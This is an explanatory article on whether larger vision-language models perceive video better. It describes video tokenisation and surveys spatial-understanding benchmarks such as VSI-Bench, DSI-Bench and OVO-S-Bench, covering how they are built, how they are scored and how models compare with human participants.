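# Does perception in vision-language models improve with model size? The evidence, and the video benchmarks that test embodied spatial understanding

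## How a vision-language model takes in a video, and what "size" and "perception" mean

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Some researchers call it a multimodal large language model. Developers usually release these models in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the numerical weights that training adjusts. A 4B model has four billion parameters. Larger models cost more to run, but robotics researchers commonly assume that they also perceive better, meaning that they pick up more of what the camera shows. *Embodied-R* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a large model to describe a video and a small one to reason about the description, on the grounds that perceptual ability rises with model size.

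Whether the assumption is true matters most to people who cannot use the large model. A drone, for example, has to carry its own computer and battery. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights of a 4B model take up 8 gigabytes of memory and those of a 235B model take up 470. *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) points to widespread demand for small models that run on the device. Designers of such devices need to know what a small model does worse. If it only plans badly, they can add a separate planner, but that won't help if the model misses the glass door, because the planner relies on what the model perceives.

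### From camera to answer

Suppose a robot films a one-minute video at 1280 by 720 pixels as it moves through a flat, and a user asks how many chairs are in the kitchen. The settings below come from Qwen3.5, a family of models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026 and whose weights anyone can download. The family includes 4B and 9B models, which fit on a fairly small computer.

Software first picks frames from the video. Qwen's default is two per second, so the model receives 120 frames from a one-minute video, while a camera filming at 30 frames per second recorded 1,800. The number of frames that reach the model is its frame budget. The model cannot see what happened between those frames. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, states that "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame." Evaluators often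 cap the budget. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, models that cannot take a video file get two frames per second up to a maximum of 500. If a video would exceed that limit, the software spaces the frames evenly across it. A 20-minute video is then reduced to one frame every 2.4 seconds, during which a person walks about three metres.

The vision encoder, a separate neural network, turns the frames into numerical features. In Qwen3.5 it cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes two consecutive frames together. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that the encoders in two other open families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, also process one frame or one pair of frames at a time. The paper builds its own video-language model on an existing encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, which processes the 32 frames of a clip jointly. An encoder that takes one frame or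 pair at a time can't connect the kitchen at second 5 with the hallway at second 40. The language model has to make that connection later, along with any estimate of how far the camera has travelled. This is one reason the size of the language model might affect an ability that sounds purely visual.

A small network called the connector then compresses the features and converts them into visual tokens, the same kind of unit that a language model uses for words and pieces of words. Qwen's connector merges each two-by-two square of features into one token. Merging saves a lot of computation, but according to the survey, it can erase small objects, short events and exact times.

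The language model inside the vision-language model, called the language backbone, then processes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two refinements made in the generation before Qwen3.5. A short text giving the time in seconds precedes each group of frames. The first three layers of the backbone also receive features from three depths of the encoder, so the backbone gets fine detail as well as the encoder's final output.

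Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels over two frames, or 2,048 pixels in all. *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, a page in the documentation for the Keras software library, lists the same patch and merge settings. The one-minute clip has 120 frames of 921,600 pixels each, which would make 54,000 tokens. But the configuration file for Qwen's 9B model caps the whole video at 25,165,824 pixels, or 12,288 tokens, so the software shrinks every frame to stay under the cap. A longer video has to fit more frames under the same cap.

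| Video and cap | Frames | Visual tokens | Tokens per pair of frames | Size of each frame in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, default cap | 120 | 12,288 | 205 | 610 × 343 |
| 5 minutes, default cap | 600 | 12,288 | 41 | 273 × 154 |
| 1 minute, no effective cap | 120 | 54,000 | 900 | 1280 × 720 |

(Rounding to whole tokens shifts these figures slightly.) In the five-minute video, a door handle that was 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 4, a quarter of the width of one patch. The model could accept a much longer input, since its context, the longest sequence it can process, is 262,144 tokens. Qwen recommends raising the cap to 469,762,048 pixels for videos of an hour or so. Other pipelines limit each frame separately, so every frame keeps its resolution however long the video is, but a long video may overflow the context. VeOmni's *Multimodal Data Processing*, a guide for people who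 train such models, describes this problem.

A larger backbone also needs more computation for each visual token. *V-JEPA-LM* reports that the backbone uses 2.1 billion arithmetic operations per visual token at 1B and 14.6 billion at 8B, while the encoder's computation stays the same. At those rates, the 12,288 tokens of the one-minute clip require about 26 trillion operations in the 1B backbone and 179 trillion in the 8B backbone. With the same amount of backbone computation, a designer could therefore give the 1B model nearly seven times as many visual tokens as the 8B model. Comparisons of model size that hold the frames constant don't test this option.

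### What grows in a larger model

When developers call a model larger, they nearly always mean that its language backbone is larger. In the Qwen3-VL family, for example, the 2B and 4B models have a vision encoder with 300 million parameters, and all the bigger models, up to 235B, have one with 400 million. From the 8B model to the 235B model, the parameter count grows almost thirtyfold while the encoder stays the same size, although the developers train it further with each model.

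Even the parameter count is ambiguous. Some backbones are dense, which means they use all their parameters on every token. Others are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them on each token. The name Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B indicates 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computation it needs per token. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a newer model for local use that accepts video and has 35 billion total parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. It needs almost four times the memory of a dense 9B model but about a third of the computation per token, so whether it counts as larger depends on whether the robot is short of memory or computing power.

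A model family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes, with broadly similar design and training. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different sizes within four open families. It ranks the models by total parameters and also lists their active parameters.

| Model family | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
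|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B | 30B (3B active), 235B (22B active) |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 38B | 30B (3B active), 241B (28B active) |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | none |
| Molmo 2 | 4B, 8B | none |

Model sizes are best compared within one family. If an 8B model from one developer beats a 4B model from another, size may not be the reason, because the two probably learned from different data and may not have received the same video input. In *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in vision-language models, a pair of frames becomes 220 tokens in Qwen3 models and 299 in Qwen2.5 models, while another design uses 545 tokens for each frame. From the same 64 frames, a Qwen3 model gets 7,040 tokens and the 545-token design gets 34,880. The number of frames can also differ. *Kairos* (2026), which tests 21 models on fine-grained questions about video, gives three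 models the video file itself and the others evenly spaced frames, with the number of frames set separately for each model.

Two people can test "the same" model and get different results. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, has one version that answers directly and another that writes out its reasoning first. *WIRE* (2026) says a comparison has to specify the exact version, reasoning mode, frame sampling, visual budget and prompt. The makers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so a high score for one of these models is not evidence for or against a benefit from size. Saxena and colleagues exclude closed models for this reason.

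Comparing models within a family removes many of these differences. Saxena and colleagues list what may still vary between sizes: the backbone's design, the vision encoder, the number of active parameters, the training data, the later training that shapes answers, and how the model processes images when it runs. Several of these vary in Qwen3-VL. The 4B and 8B models use different encoders, and the 30B mixture-of-experts model has more total parameters than the dense 8B model but less than half as many active ones. The developers also improve their lightweight models by distillation, in which a small model trains to reproduce a stronger model's outputs. This distillation uses only text, so it changes the backbone and not the encoder, but the developers find that it also helps on tasks with images. Because the small models learn partly from a larger one, the gap between sizes is probably narrower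 than size alone would make it.

A controlled experiment would change only the language model. Endo and Yeung-Levy come close. They build their own models with one type of vision encoder, one type of connector and one set of visual training data, and vary the language model from 8B down to 0.6B. But the four language models come ready-made from the Qwen3 series, each with its own training history, and the models built from them are research models that answer questions about still images. Model families on the market are what a robot would actually run, but nobody outside the company controls how the sizes differ, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

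### Perception, reasoning and point of view

Perception means extracting what is visible, such as objects and their attributes, positions and motion. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from that information. Endo and Yeung-Levy define the terms in much the same way, describing reasoning as a later step that uses the visual details to produce the answer. In the kitchen, picking out four chairs and a table is perception, and concluding that a family of five needs another chair is reasoning.

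Other cases are harder to classify, such as judging how far the nearest chair is from the robot. Zhao and colleagues count recognising objects, edges and colours as perception, and inferring distances as reasoning. Qwen3-VL's developers treat a very similar task as recognition. They train the model to go straight from a single picture to a box that gives an object's position in three dimensions.

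Estimating distance can reasonably be classed as perception or as reasoning, because a model could reach the answer by either route. It might produce "two metres" in one step, just as it produces "chair". Or it might identify a door beside the chair and use the typical height of a door, about two metres, to calculate the distance from the door's height in the picture. Both routes can give the same number, so a benchmark that scores only the number cannot distinguish them. If larger models estimate distances better, this shows that size improves perception if distance is classed as perception, but only that it improves reasoning under Zhao and colleagues' definition.

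Point of view makes the border even harder to draw. An egocentric description locates things relative to the observer, as in "the fridge is behind me, to the left", and becomes false when the observer turns round. An allocentric description uses a frame that does not depend on the observer, as a floor plan does, so the fridge is "against the wall opposite the window". A moving robot films egocentric video, from a narrow first-person view in which neighbouring frames overlap heavily. Embodied spatial understanding means knowing the layout of a space and one's own place in it from such a view, and it often requires converting one kind of description into the other. If no single frame shows both the fridge and the sofa, finding the distance between them requires combining several views and allowing for the camera's movement between them. Benchmarks such as VSI-Bench, which asks about videos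 of rooms, include questions of this sort. A wrong answer may come from a missed object, a poor estimate of the camera's path or a mistake in the final calculation.

### Three views on model size

Researchers hold three main views on how model size affects perception. The first is that perception improves as models grow, so a designer who picks a small model loses some of what the camera shows. The second is that perception levels off or even gets worse beyond a certain size, while other abilities may keep improving. The third is that training matters more than size, and a small model trained on the right data can match or beat a much larger one.

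## How VSI-Bench turns videos of rooms into spatial questions

VSI-Bench is the most widely used test of embodied spatial understanding, so arguments about model size often depend on what a VSI-Bench score means. Yang, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Thinking in Space* in December 2024 and presented it the following year at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, including homes, offices, labs and factories. *SpatialDuet* (2026) splits the questions into two halves that total 5,130. A model receives a video and a question, and answers with a number or a multiple-choice option.

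### From room scans to questions

Nobody can tell by watching a video that a kettle is exactly 1.8 metres from a suitcase, so Yang and colleagues used videos that came with measurements. They took 150 from the public dataset ARKitScenes, 88 from ScanNet and 50 from ScanNet++. The datasets' creators had filmed rooms to reconstruct them in 3D, and had labelled the objects in the reconstructions. All 288 videos come from the datasets' validation sets, which developers are supposed to keep out of training.

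The videos in VSI-Bench were recorded to scan rooms, which limits what the benchmark can test. The person scanning sweeps the camera over the whole room, while a robot doing a task sees only the parts it passes. Nothing in the rooms moves, either. A good score therefore shows that a model can answer spatial questions about a static room from a video that covers all of it.

The three datasets store their labels differently, so the team converted them to one format. It lists each scene's floor area, room centre and number of objects in each category, along with a box giving each object's position and dimensions. The team left out rare categories and very small objects to test spatial understanding rather than sharp eyesight. VSI-Bench will therefore probably not show whether larger models are better at detecting small objects, such as keys on a table.

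Software then writes most of the questions from templates. To ask about a distance, it inserts the names of two objects into a fixed sentence and calculates the answer from their boxes. It discards questions with near-ties. If a question asks which of four objects is closest to the door, for example, their distances from the door must differ by at least 15 centimetres, or 30 centimetres in a room larger than 40 square metres. The software also caps the number of questions per room so that a few cluttered rooms do not dominate the test. None of this applies to the route-planning questions, which people wrote by hand.

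People also checked the results, removing scenes whose 3D reconstruction had large gaps, where the labels might not match the video, and verifying the object counts. Reviewers then answered the questions without seeing the answer key and flagged any whose official answer looked wrong. The team traced each problem to its source, such as a bad label or a loosely worded question template, and corrected the other questions it affected. They repeated this several times, but other researchers later found remaining errors.

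### Eight tasks in three groups

Yang and colleagues divide the tasks into three groups: configuration (how a space is laid out), measurement, and time and memory. The last group has only one task, appearance order. The examples below paraphrase questions about one flat.

| Group | Task | Example | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Object count | How many bookshelves are there? | Number (here 2) |
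| Configuration | Relative distance | Which is closest to the shoe rack: the microwave, the trash can, the pillow or the plant? | One of four objects |
| Configuration | Relative direction | You stand by the sofa and face the suitcase. Where is the microwave? | Front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right |
| Configuration | Route plan | You start at the door, walk to the table, turn, and walk to the power strip. Which way do you turn? | Left, right or back |
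| Measurement | Absolute distance | How far apart are the kettle and the suitcase? | Metres (here 1.8) |
| Measurement | Object size | How long is the sofa's longest side? | Centimetres (here 282) |
| Measurement | Room size | What is the floor area? | Square metres (here 54.1) |
| Order | Appearance order | In what order do the microwave, sofa, trash can and pillow first appear? | One of four orders |

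Relative direction questions come in three levels of difficulty. The easy questions offer only left and right, the medium ones add "back", and the hard ones use the four diagonal directions in the table. At every level, the model has to turn the camera's egocentric views into an allocentric layout, then work out what a person standing by the sofa would see, though the camera may never have had that viewpoint. Route planning often requires the same conversion several times, because a route has between two and five movements and the model has to fill in every turn.

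Appearance order needs much less geometry. An object counts as having appeared once enough of its pixels are visible, so a model mainly has to detect objects and keep track of when each one appeared. Object count also depends heavily on perception, although the model must still recognise that the chair at second 40 is the same one that appeared at second 5. By contrast, a model could estimate the size of a sofa using little visual detail, since most sofas are about two metres long.

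Yang and colleagues say that every task requires perception, language and a sense of time, plus varying amounts of spatial reasoning. The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores, so the task with hand-written routes counts as much as the task of estimating an object's length, such as a sofa's. The overall score can therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with better perception.

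### How the benchmark scores a number

Scoring is simple for the four multiple-choice tasks, where the score is the percentage of correct answers. For the four numerical tasks, an exact match would be too strict, because a model that says 1.9 metres when the truth is 1.8 has done well. Yang and colleagues use mean relative accuracy (MRA), which gives partial credit for closeness:

$$e = \frac{|a - t|}{t}, \qquad \text{MRA} = \frac{\text{number of } k \in \{1, 2, \dots, 10\} \text{ with } e < 0.05\,k}{10}$$

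Here t is the true value, a is the model's answer and e is the relative error. MRA is the share of ten thresholds (50%, 45% and so on down to 5%) that the error falls below.

Suppose two objects are 2.0 metres apart and the model answers 2.36. The answer is off by 0.36 metres, a relative error of 18%. That is below the thresholds of 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20%, but not below 15, 10 or 5%. The answer passes seven of the ten tests and scores 0.7.

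An answer that is off by at least half the true value scores zero, so if the true distance is 2 metres, answers of 3 metres and 30 metres both score zero. This rule is harsh on counting questions because many of the true counts are small, although the benchmark never asks about objects that occur only once. If a room has two chairs and the model says three, it scores zero. If the room has four and the model says three, it scores 0.5, and an answer of nine when there are ten scores 0.8. Because wrong answers can earn partial credit, a score of 73 on object count does not mean that the model counted correctly in 73% of rooms.

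### What guessers and people score

One of the benchmark's two baselines for guessing is the score from picking an option at random. This is 25% for relative distance and appearance order, which always have four options, and 36.1% for relative direction, averaged over its three difficulty levels. Questions with numerical answers have no options to pick from, so this baseline doesn't apply to them.

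The second baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer to each task. It is hard for a general model to beat, because the baseline has the unfair advantage of using answer frequencies that the model has no access to. A model trained on thousands of similar questions might have learned those frequencies, which would make the baseline easy to beat. Yang and colleagues put the baseline's overall score at 34.0, although the eight task scores they list average 35.5.

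*Thinking in Space* also tested people on 400 of the questions, 50 from each task. Participants had unlimited time and could watch the videos as often as they liked. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, answered the same 400 questions. The scores in the table come from the paper's project page.

| Task | Most common answer (all questions) | People (400 questions) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (same 400) |
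|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 62.1 | 94.3 | 49.6 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 | 94.7 | 46.0 |
| Relative direction | 47.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |
| Route plan | 28.4 | 95.8 | 42.0 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 | 47.0 | 28.8 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 45.9 | 49.4 |
| Appearance order | 25.2 | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Overall | 34.0 | 79.2 | 48.8 |

People scored between 94 and 100 on the configuration and order tasks, at least 32 points ahead of the model on each. On measurement they led by 18 points for distances and by 2 for object sizes, and on room size they were slightly behind. (With only 50 questions per task, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance.)

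People are not very good at estimating distances in metres. A person who misjudged every distance by 25 to 30% would score 50, slightly more than the participants did, and always answering with the most common distance scores 32. Human performance is therefore a low standard for a model to beat on measurement, but a very high one to match on relative direction.

In the first tests of 15 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro led with about 45 on the full set of questions. Two open models with 72 billion parameters scored 4 to 5 points lower. Seven of the 12 open models scored below the most-common-answer baseline of 34.0, and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched it exactly. But GPT-4o received only 16 frames per video. By April 2025, the leaderboard of *Thinking in Space* had a second entry for GPT-4o, which scored 47.8 with 64 frames. Its score for absolute distance rose from 5.3 to 34.1. The extra frames may not explain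 the whole improvement, since other details of the two tests may also have differed. Still, a 14-point change for a model with the same name shows how much a score can depend on the set-up.

### The best scores of late 2026

The largest gains since then have come from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data. Software can write VSI-Bench questions from labelled scans, so it can also write training questions of the same type in any quantity. VLM-3R, a 7B model, was trained on 208,000 spatial questions and scored 60.9. Cambrian-S, also 7B, was trained on 590,000 and scored 67.5. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* used up to eight million samples and reported a score of 68.8.

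In the second half of 2026, several fine-tuned models scored above 70. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3 for its 10B model, *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 for a 4B model, and *DK-VLM* (2026) reports 74.3 for an 8B model. The largest model in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a family of models for robots, scores 75.0. The highest published score appears to be 75.3, which *Render to Reason* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports for a 9B model given 128 frames of each video.

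That model combines Qwen3-VL with a second network that estimates the 3D shape of the scene and the position of the camera, a combination several teams had already tried. Wu and colleagues found that the extra geometry barely helped if the model then trained only on ordinary spatial questions, because it could answer most of them from the appearance of the frames and from patterns in language. They therefore added an exercise that requires geometry. The model sees five frames of a room, receives a new camera position, and fills in a 16-by-16 grid with what would be visible from there, such as floor, wall, table or cabinet. In a controlled comparison on a 4B version of Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning on questions alone gave a score of 66.0, adding the geometry network raised it to 67.0, and adding the exercise raised it to 68.2, so most of the model's score does not depend on the new method.

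Small differences between published scores mean little, because different teams get different results from the same model. Cosmos-Reason2-32B, a model for robotics, scores 58.0 in *Cosmos 3* (2026) and 67.0 in *RynnBrain 1.1*. The earlier RynnBrain 8B scores 63.0 in *Cosmos 3* and 70.9 in *RynnBrain 1.1*. With gaps of eight or nine points between test set-ups, it is unclear which of the models scoring between 72 and 75 is best.

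General models, those not built specifically for spatial questions, score lower. The best of them, the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, scores 66.6 in the tests of *RynnBrain 1.1*. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scores 49.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 48.8 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 44.4. *Cosmos 3* reports 47.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Space-X* (2026) reports 53.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three companies have since released stronger models, so closed models can probably score higher now. Still, none of the closed models tested here beats Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2024 score by as much as ten points, while the fine-tuned models beat it by about 30.

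Qwen's lead over the closed models may also come from its training. Qwen is labeled a "general" model, but its developers had already trained the previous generation to locate objects in three dimensions.

### Have models passed people?

No published model has reached the human average of 79.2, and the best is 3.9 points short. The scores for individual tasks are more informative than this gap. The table compares people with Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own, the same model inside the *Space-X* agent system, and the 9B model from Wu and colleagues. *Space-X* selects parts of the video and keeps records of the objects and events in them.

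| Task | People | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash in an agent system | Fine-tuned 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 94.3 | 45.9 | 49.5 | 73.4 |
| Relative distance | 94.7 | 59.6 | 71.4 | 79.0 |
| Relative direction | 95.8 | 52.7 | 67.2 | 94.0 |
| Route plan | 95.8 | 53.1 | 87.5 | 47.4 |
| Absolute distance | 47.0 | 30.4 | 40.0 | 65.8 |
| Object size | 60.4 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 79.3 |
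| Room size | 45.9 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 76.5 |
| Appearance order | 100.0 | 59.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Overall | 79.2 | 53.1 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

The fine-tuned model beats people on all three measurement tasks, by 19 to 31 points. It nearly matches them on relative direction and trails them on the other four tasks, including by 13 points on appearance order and 48 on route planning. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats people on object size and room size without special training.

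The fine-tuned model scores below the human average only because of route planning. If it planned routes as well as the agent system does, its overall score would be 80.3, above the human average, but it would still do worse than people on every task except measurement. Judging a model's perception therefore requires the task scores, even when its overall VSI-Bench score is above the human average.

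The model's weakness on routes may come from its training data, which contained 290,000 spatial questions from a large existing collection but only 4,000 about routes. The training data may also explain some of its strength on measurement. The training rooms come from ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes, which also supplied the test videos, so the model could learn how large such rooms tend to be and that "distance" means the gap between two labelled boxes. The people who took the test had no such practice. Familiarity with the benchmark probably explains some of the model's lead over them, but a score of 94 on relative direction would be hard to reach through familiarity alone, since always choosing the most common answer scores only 47.9.

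Object count, one of the tasks closest to perception, has improved least. By April 2025, InternVL3-78B, an open model, had scored 71.2 on counting and 48.4 overall. The overall record has since risen by 27 points, but the fine-tuned 9B model is only two points better at counting than InternVL3-78B. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 45.9 on counting, well below the 62.1 it would get by always guessing the most common number. Harsh scoring of small counts and errors in the answer key may each explain part of this. On ReVSI, a later version of the benchmark with corrected labels, Wu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro overtakes their own model, by 60.9 to 54.5.

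Some systems give the model tools to get around its limits, so their scores partly measure the tools. *SpaceMCP* (2026) connects a general model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to an outside interface that helps it answer spatial questions. Preparing a one-minute video takes about eight seconds on a single high-end data-centre chip, and the model can reuse the result for every question about that video. Because Google does not disclose Gemini's size, *SpaceMCP* also tests two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, each with and without the interface. Only the scores without the interface are evidence of what the models perceive on their own.

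## Tests of motion, time, long video and outdoor space

VSI-Bench leaves out much of what a moving robot has to perceive. It covers only static indoor spaces, and the model sees the whole video before it answers. A delivery drone has to handle traffic, flights of several minutes, and questions that come up mid-flight. Larger models may handle some of these demands better and not others, so VSI-Bench results can't show whether size helps with all of them.

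Older video benchmarks don't test spatial understanding well, because they mostly test whether a model can follow events. EgoSchema, from 2023, has about 5,000 questions on first-person clips of people's activities. *KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detailed written description of the video is often enough to answer these questions, so a model can often answer them without knowing where anything is. MVBench focuses on how things change over time, according to *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025).

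### A moving observer outdoors

*UrbanVideo-Bench* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,547 clips, between 10 seconds and 10 minutes long, showing the view from real or simulated drones flying among buildings. Some clips come from two small drones in the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Zhaoqing. The rest come from two simulators, one modelled on Beijing and one with invented cities. One group of people wrote destinations or routes, such as "fly to the white building, turn right and stop at the lake", and experienced pilots then flew them. The clips therefore show roughly what a drone would record while carrying out a task.

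The benchmark has about 5,200 multiple-choice questions in 16 tasks. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5 | What is next to the café? |
| Perception | 5 | How does the drone's distance from the rooftop with solar panels change after it descends to street level? |
| Reasoning | 3 | Why did the drone descend after climbing alongside the cylindrical building? |
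| Navigation | 3 | Given the route, which control action comes next? |

The developers chose the group names. Their "perception" group includes judging which of two manoeuvres took longer and summarising the flight as a map, which both also require memory and some reasoning. So a higher score in that group does not by itself mean that a model picks up more of what the camera shows.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the questions by narrating each clip, extracting the key facts and filling in question templates. Several models then tried to answer each question without the video, and the team deleted the questions that every model got right. This blind filter was lenient, since a question stayed in if even one model got it wrong. People then spent over 800 hours correcting the drafts. Some options marked correct mentioned landmarks that never appeared in the video, many directions were wrong,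 and a goal such as "the main entrance" was ambiguous when several buildings stood nearby.

When the benchmark came out in March 2025, the best of the 17 models was Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which got 45.5% of the questions right. Random guessing gets 19.7%, and the main results include no human score for comparison. The plain average of the model's 16 task scores is 55.7, ten points higher than its overall score, presumably because the harder tasks have more questions. It scored 78.2 on changes in distance but 29.6 on choosing the next control action. The model received only 32 frames per clip, which in a ten-minute flight is about one frame every 19 seconds.

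The models' mistakes show why perceiving self-motion is a separate ability. A drone's camera can tilt while the drone hovers, and models often mistook the tilt for a climb or a descent. People also tilt a handheld camera when they scan a room, but no VSI-Bench question depends on telling a tilt from a change in height.

### Moving objects, and what happens next

If a car drifts left across the picture, the car may be moving left, or the camera may be moving right or turning right on the spot. To tell these apart, a model has to compare the car with the background. *DSI-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 943 short videos, most of them from existing collections of camera and object motion, and over 1,700 questions with four options each. A typical question is whether the observer moved forward-left, forward-right, backward-left or backward-right relative to the starting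 position. People labelled the motion in each video, and software turned the labels into questions.

Every clip comes in four versions: the original, a mirror image, the original played backwards, and the mirror image played backwards. The correct answers change to match, so "forward" becomes "backward" when the clip runs in reverse, and a clockwise turn becomes counterclockwise in the mirror image. The four versions allow two scores. The lenient one counts every version separately, while the strict one counts a group of four only if the model gets at least three right.

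In October 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result among the vision-language models, with 46.9% on the lenient score and 27.1% on the strict one. Zhang and colleagues report no human score. To interpret the drop, suppose that a model has the same chance p of getting each version right, and that its four answers are independent of each other. Its chance of passing a group is then

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

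For random guessing (p = 0.25), this comes to 5.1%. (The paper's table gives 0.05%, which looks like the fraction 0.05 with a percent sign added.) With p = 0.469 it comes to 26.8%, almost exactly what Gemini scored. A model that fully understood 46.9% of the clips and failed completely on the rest would have scored 46.9% on both measures. Gemini may well understand some clips and follow misleading habits on others, which could produce the same score, but the result is little evidence of a stable grasp of particular scenes.

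The team found that models picked options containing the word "forward" far more often than those options were correct, perhaps because people, animals and vehicles in training videos mostly move forwards. Models also mistook a camera turning on the spot for one moving sideways. SpatialTrackerV2, a specialised network that tracks points and estimates the camera's path, scored only 42.4% on the lenient measure, but its 35.7% on the strict one was higher than any vision-language model's score. So the videos contain enough information for more consistent answers than the vision-language models gave. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the researchers corrected some of the network's inputs by hand and left out questions about which way objects were facing.

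*GTR-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can follow a moving object as it leaves one camera's view and enters another's, using networks of real cameras and a map of their locations. People score 78.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 34.9%. Because the video comes from a camera network rather than a robot, the benchmark tests tracking, forecasting and map reading more than first-person perception.

Unlike DSI-Bench, SCP-Bench hides the motion that the question is about. *SCP* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduced the benchmark, which has 2,500 questions on 1,181 clips of cooking, sport, driving, factory work and other scenes. Annotators cut each clip in two, and the model sees one part and has to work out what happens in the other, which may come earlier or later. In one clip, a child on a swing comes towards the camera, and the question is whether the swing will continue forward, stop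 and reverse, or drift sideways when it reaches its closest point.

People answer 89.6% of the questions correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, answers 66.2% correctly, five percentage points more than the runner-up, Qwen3-VL-235B. GPT-5 also selected the clips and drafted the questions and incorrect answer choices, and people checked its work. This may explain part of its lead, since GPT-5 might find it easier to reject incorrect choices it wrote itself.

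SCP-Bench may also depend less on motion than its design suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that four models did slightly better when given only the frame at the cut than when given the whole visible part of the clip. Playing the visible part backwards lowered the scores of four models by two points at most. The team also showed three models the hidden part, so they no longer had to predict anything. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 47.5 to 55.0 and InternVL3.5's from 50.5 to 58.6, while MiniCPM-V-4.5's stayed at about 44. These models often gave wrong answers even when they could watch the event, so a wrong answer on SCP-Bench is not always a failed prediction.

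### Questions in the middle of a video

A household robot has to answer questions while it is moving, using only what it has seen so far. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recreates this by giving every question a time stamp. The model receives only the video up to that moment, which averages 8.8 minutes. The 1,680 questions cover 348 videos, including tours of homes, everyday activities, city walks and drives. Twelve annotators wrote all the questions by hand, which took about 800 hours including checks.

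The questions fall into four levels. For each question, the annotators marked the shortest stretch of video that contains the evidence.

| Level | What the model needs | Example | Median length of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current view | Which surface is supporting the cleaning rag? | 2 seconds |
| 2 | Memory of things now out of view | In which room did you last see the red backpack? | 37 seconds |
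| 3 | Imagining a change or planning a route | If you removed the bookshelf, could you see the window from the doorway? | 2 seconds |
| 4 | An allocentric map | Which floor plan matches the path you have walked? | 279 seconds |

This makes the benchmark unusually useful for studying the effect of model size. Level 1 tests almost only perception, so if a larger model improves only on levels 2 to 4, better perception is probably not the reason.

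Five people answered the full set under two conditions, scoring 92.2 when they knew the question and could rewind, and 86.6 when they heard the question only after watching. The best model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.2. It received the question and 128 frames spread evenly over the video so far, or about one every four seconds in a video of average length. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the people who could rewind, who scored 33 points higher. Only a few specialised models processed the video piece by piece without knowing the question, as a robot would have to.

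The text of the questions helps models only a little. GPT-5.4 scored 37.1 without any video, compared with 31.3 for random guessing. The answer options help more. In a trial with 200 of the questions, models scored 10.5 points lower when they had to answer in their own words, so some of their correct answers probably depended on having options to choose from.

Level 4 was the weakest level for 32 of the 38 systems. On matching the walked path to a floor plan, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.6, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing, while people who could rewind the video scored 83.0. This task has few questions, so the model's score is imprecise, but the gap between the model and people is far too large to be chance.

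### Building a map of a home or a neighbourhood

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test this weakness more closely. *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated interiors, which allow any camera position and exact calculation of the answers. The model watches a video that explores the whole space, then gets a still picture taken from a spot the camera never visited and has to answer as if standing there. One question is "In which direction relative to you is the armchair?" The armchair appears in the video but not in the still picture, so the model has to work out where the picture was taken and remember where the armchair was.

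The answer is an angle, and the score is the fraction of three error limits (15, 30 and 45 degrees) that it falls within. An answer 20 degrees off is within two of the three and scores 0.67. This is more exact than VSI-Bench, where "front-left" covers a quarter of a circle. In other tasks, the model must give a distance in metres or a point on a map, or pick the right floor plan out of four. The benchmark has 12 tasks and 2,762 questions, and people checked that each question was answerable.

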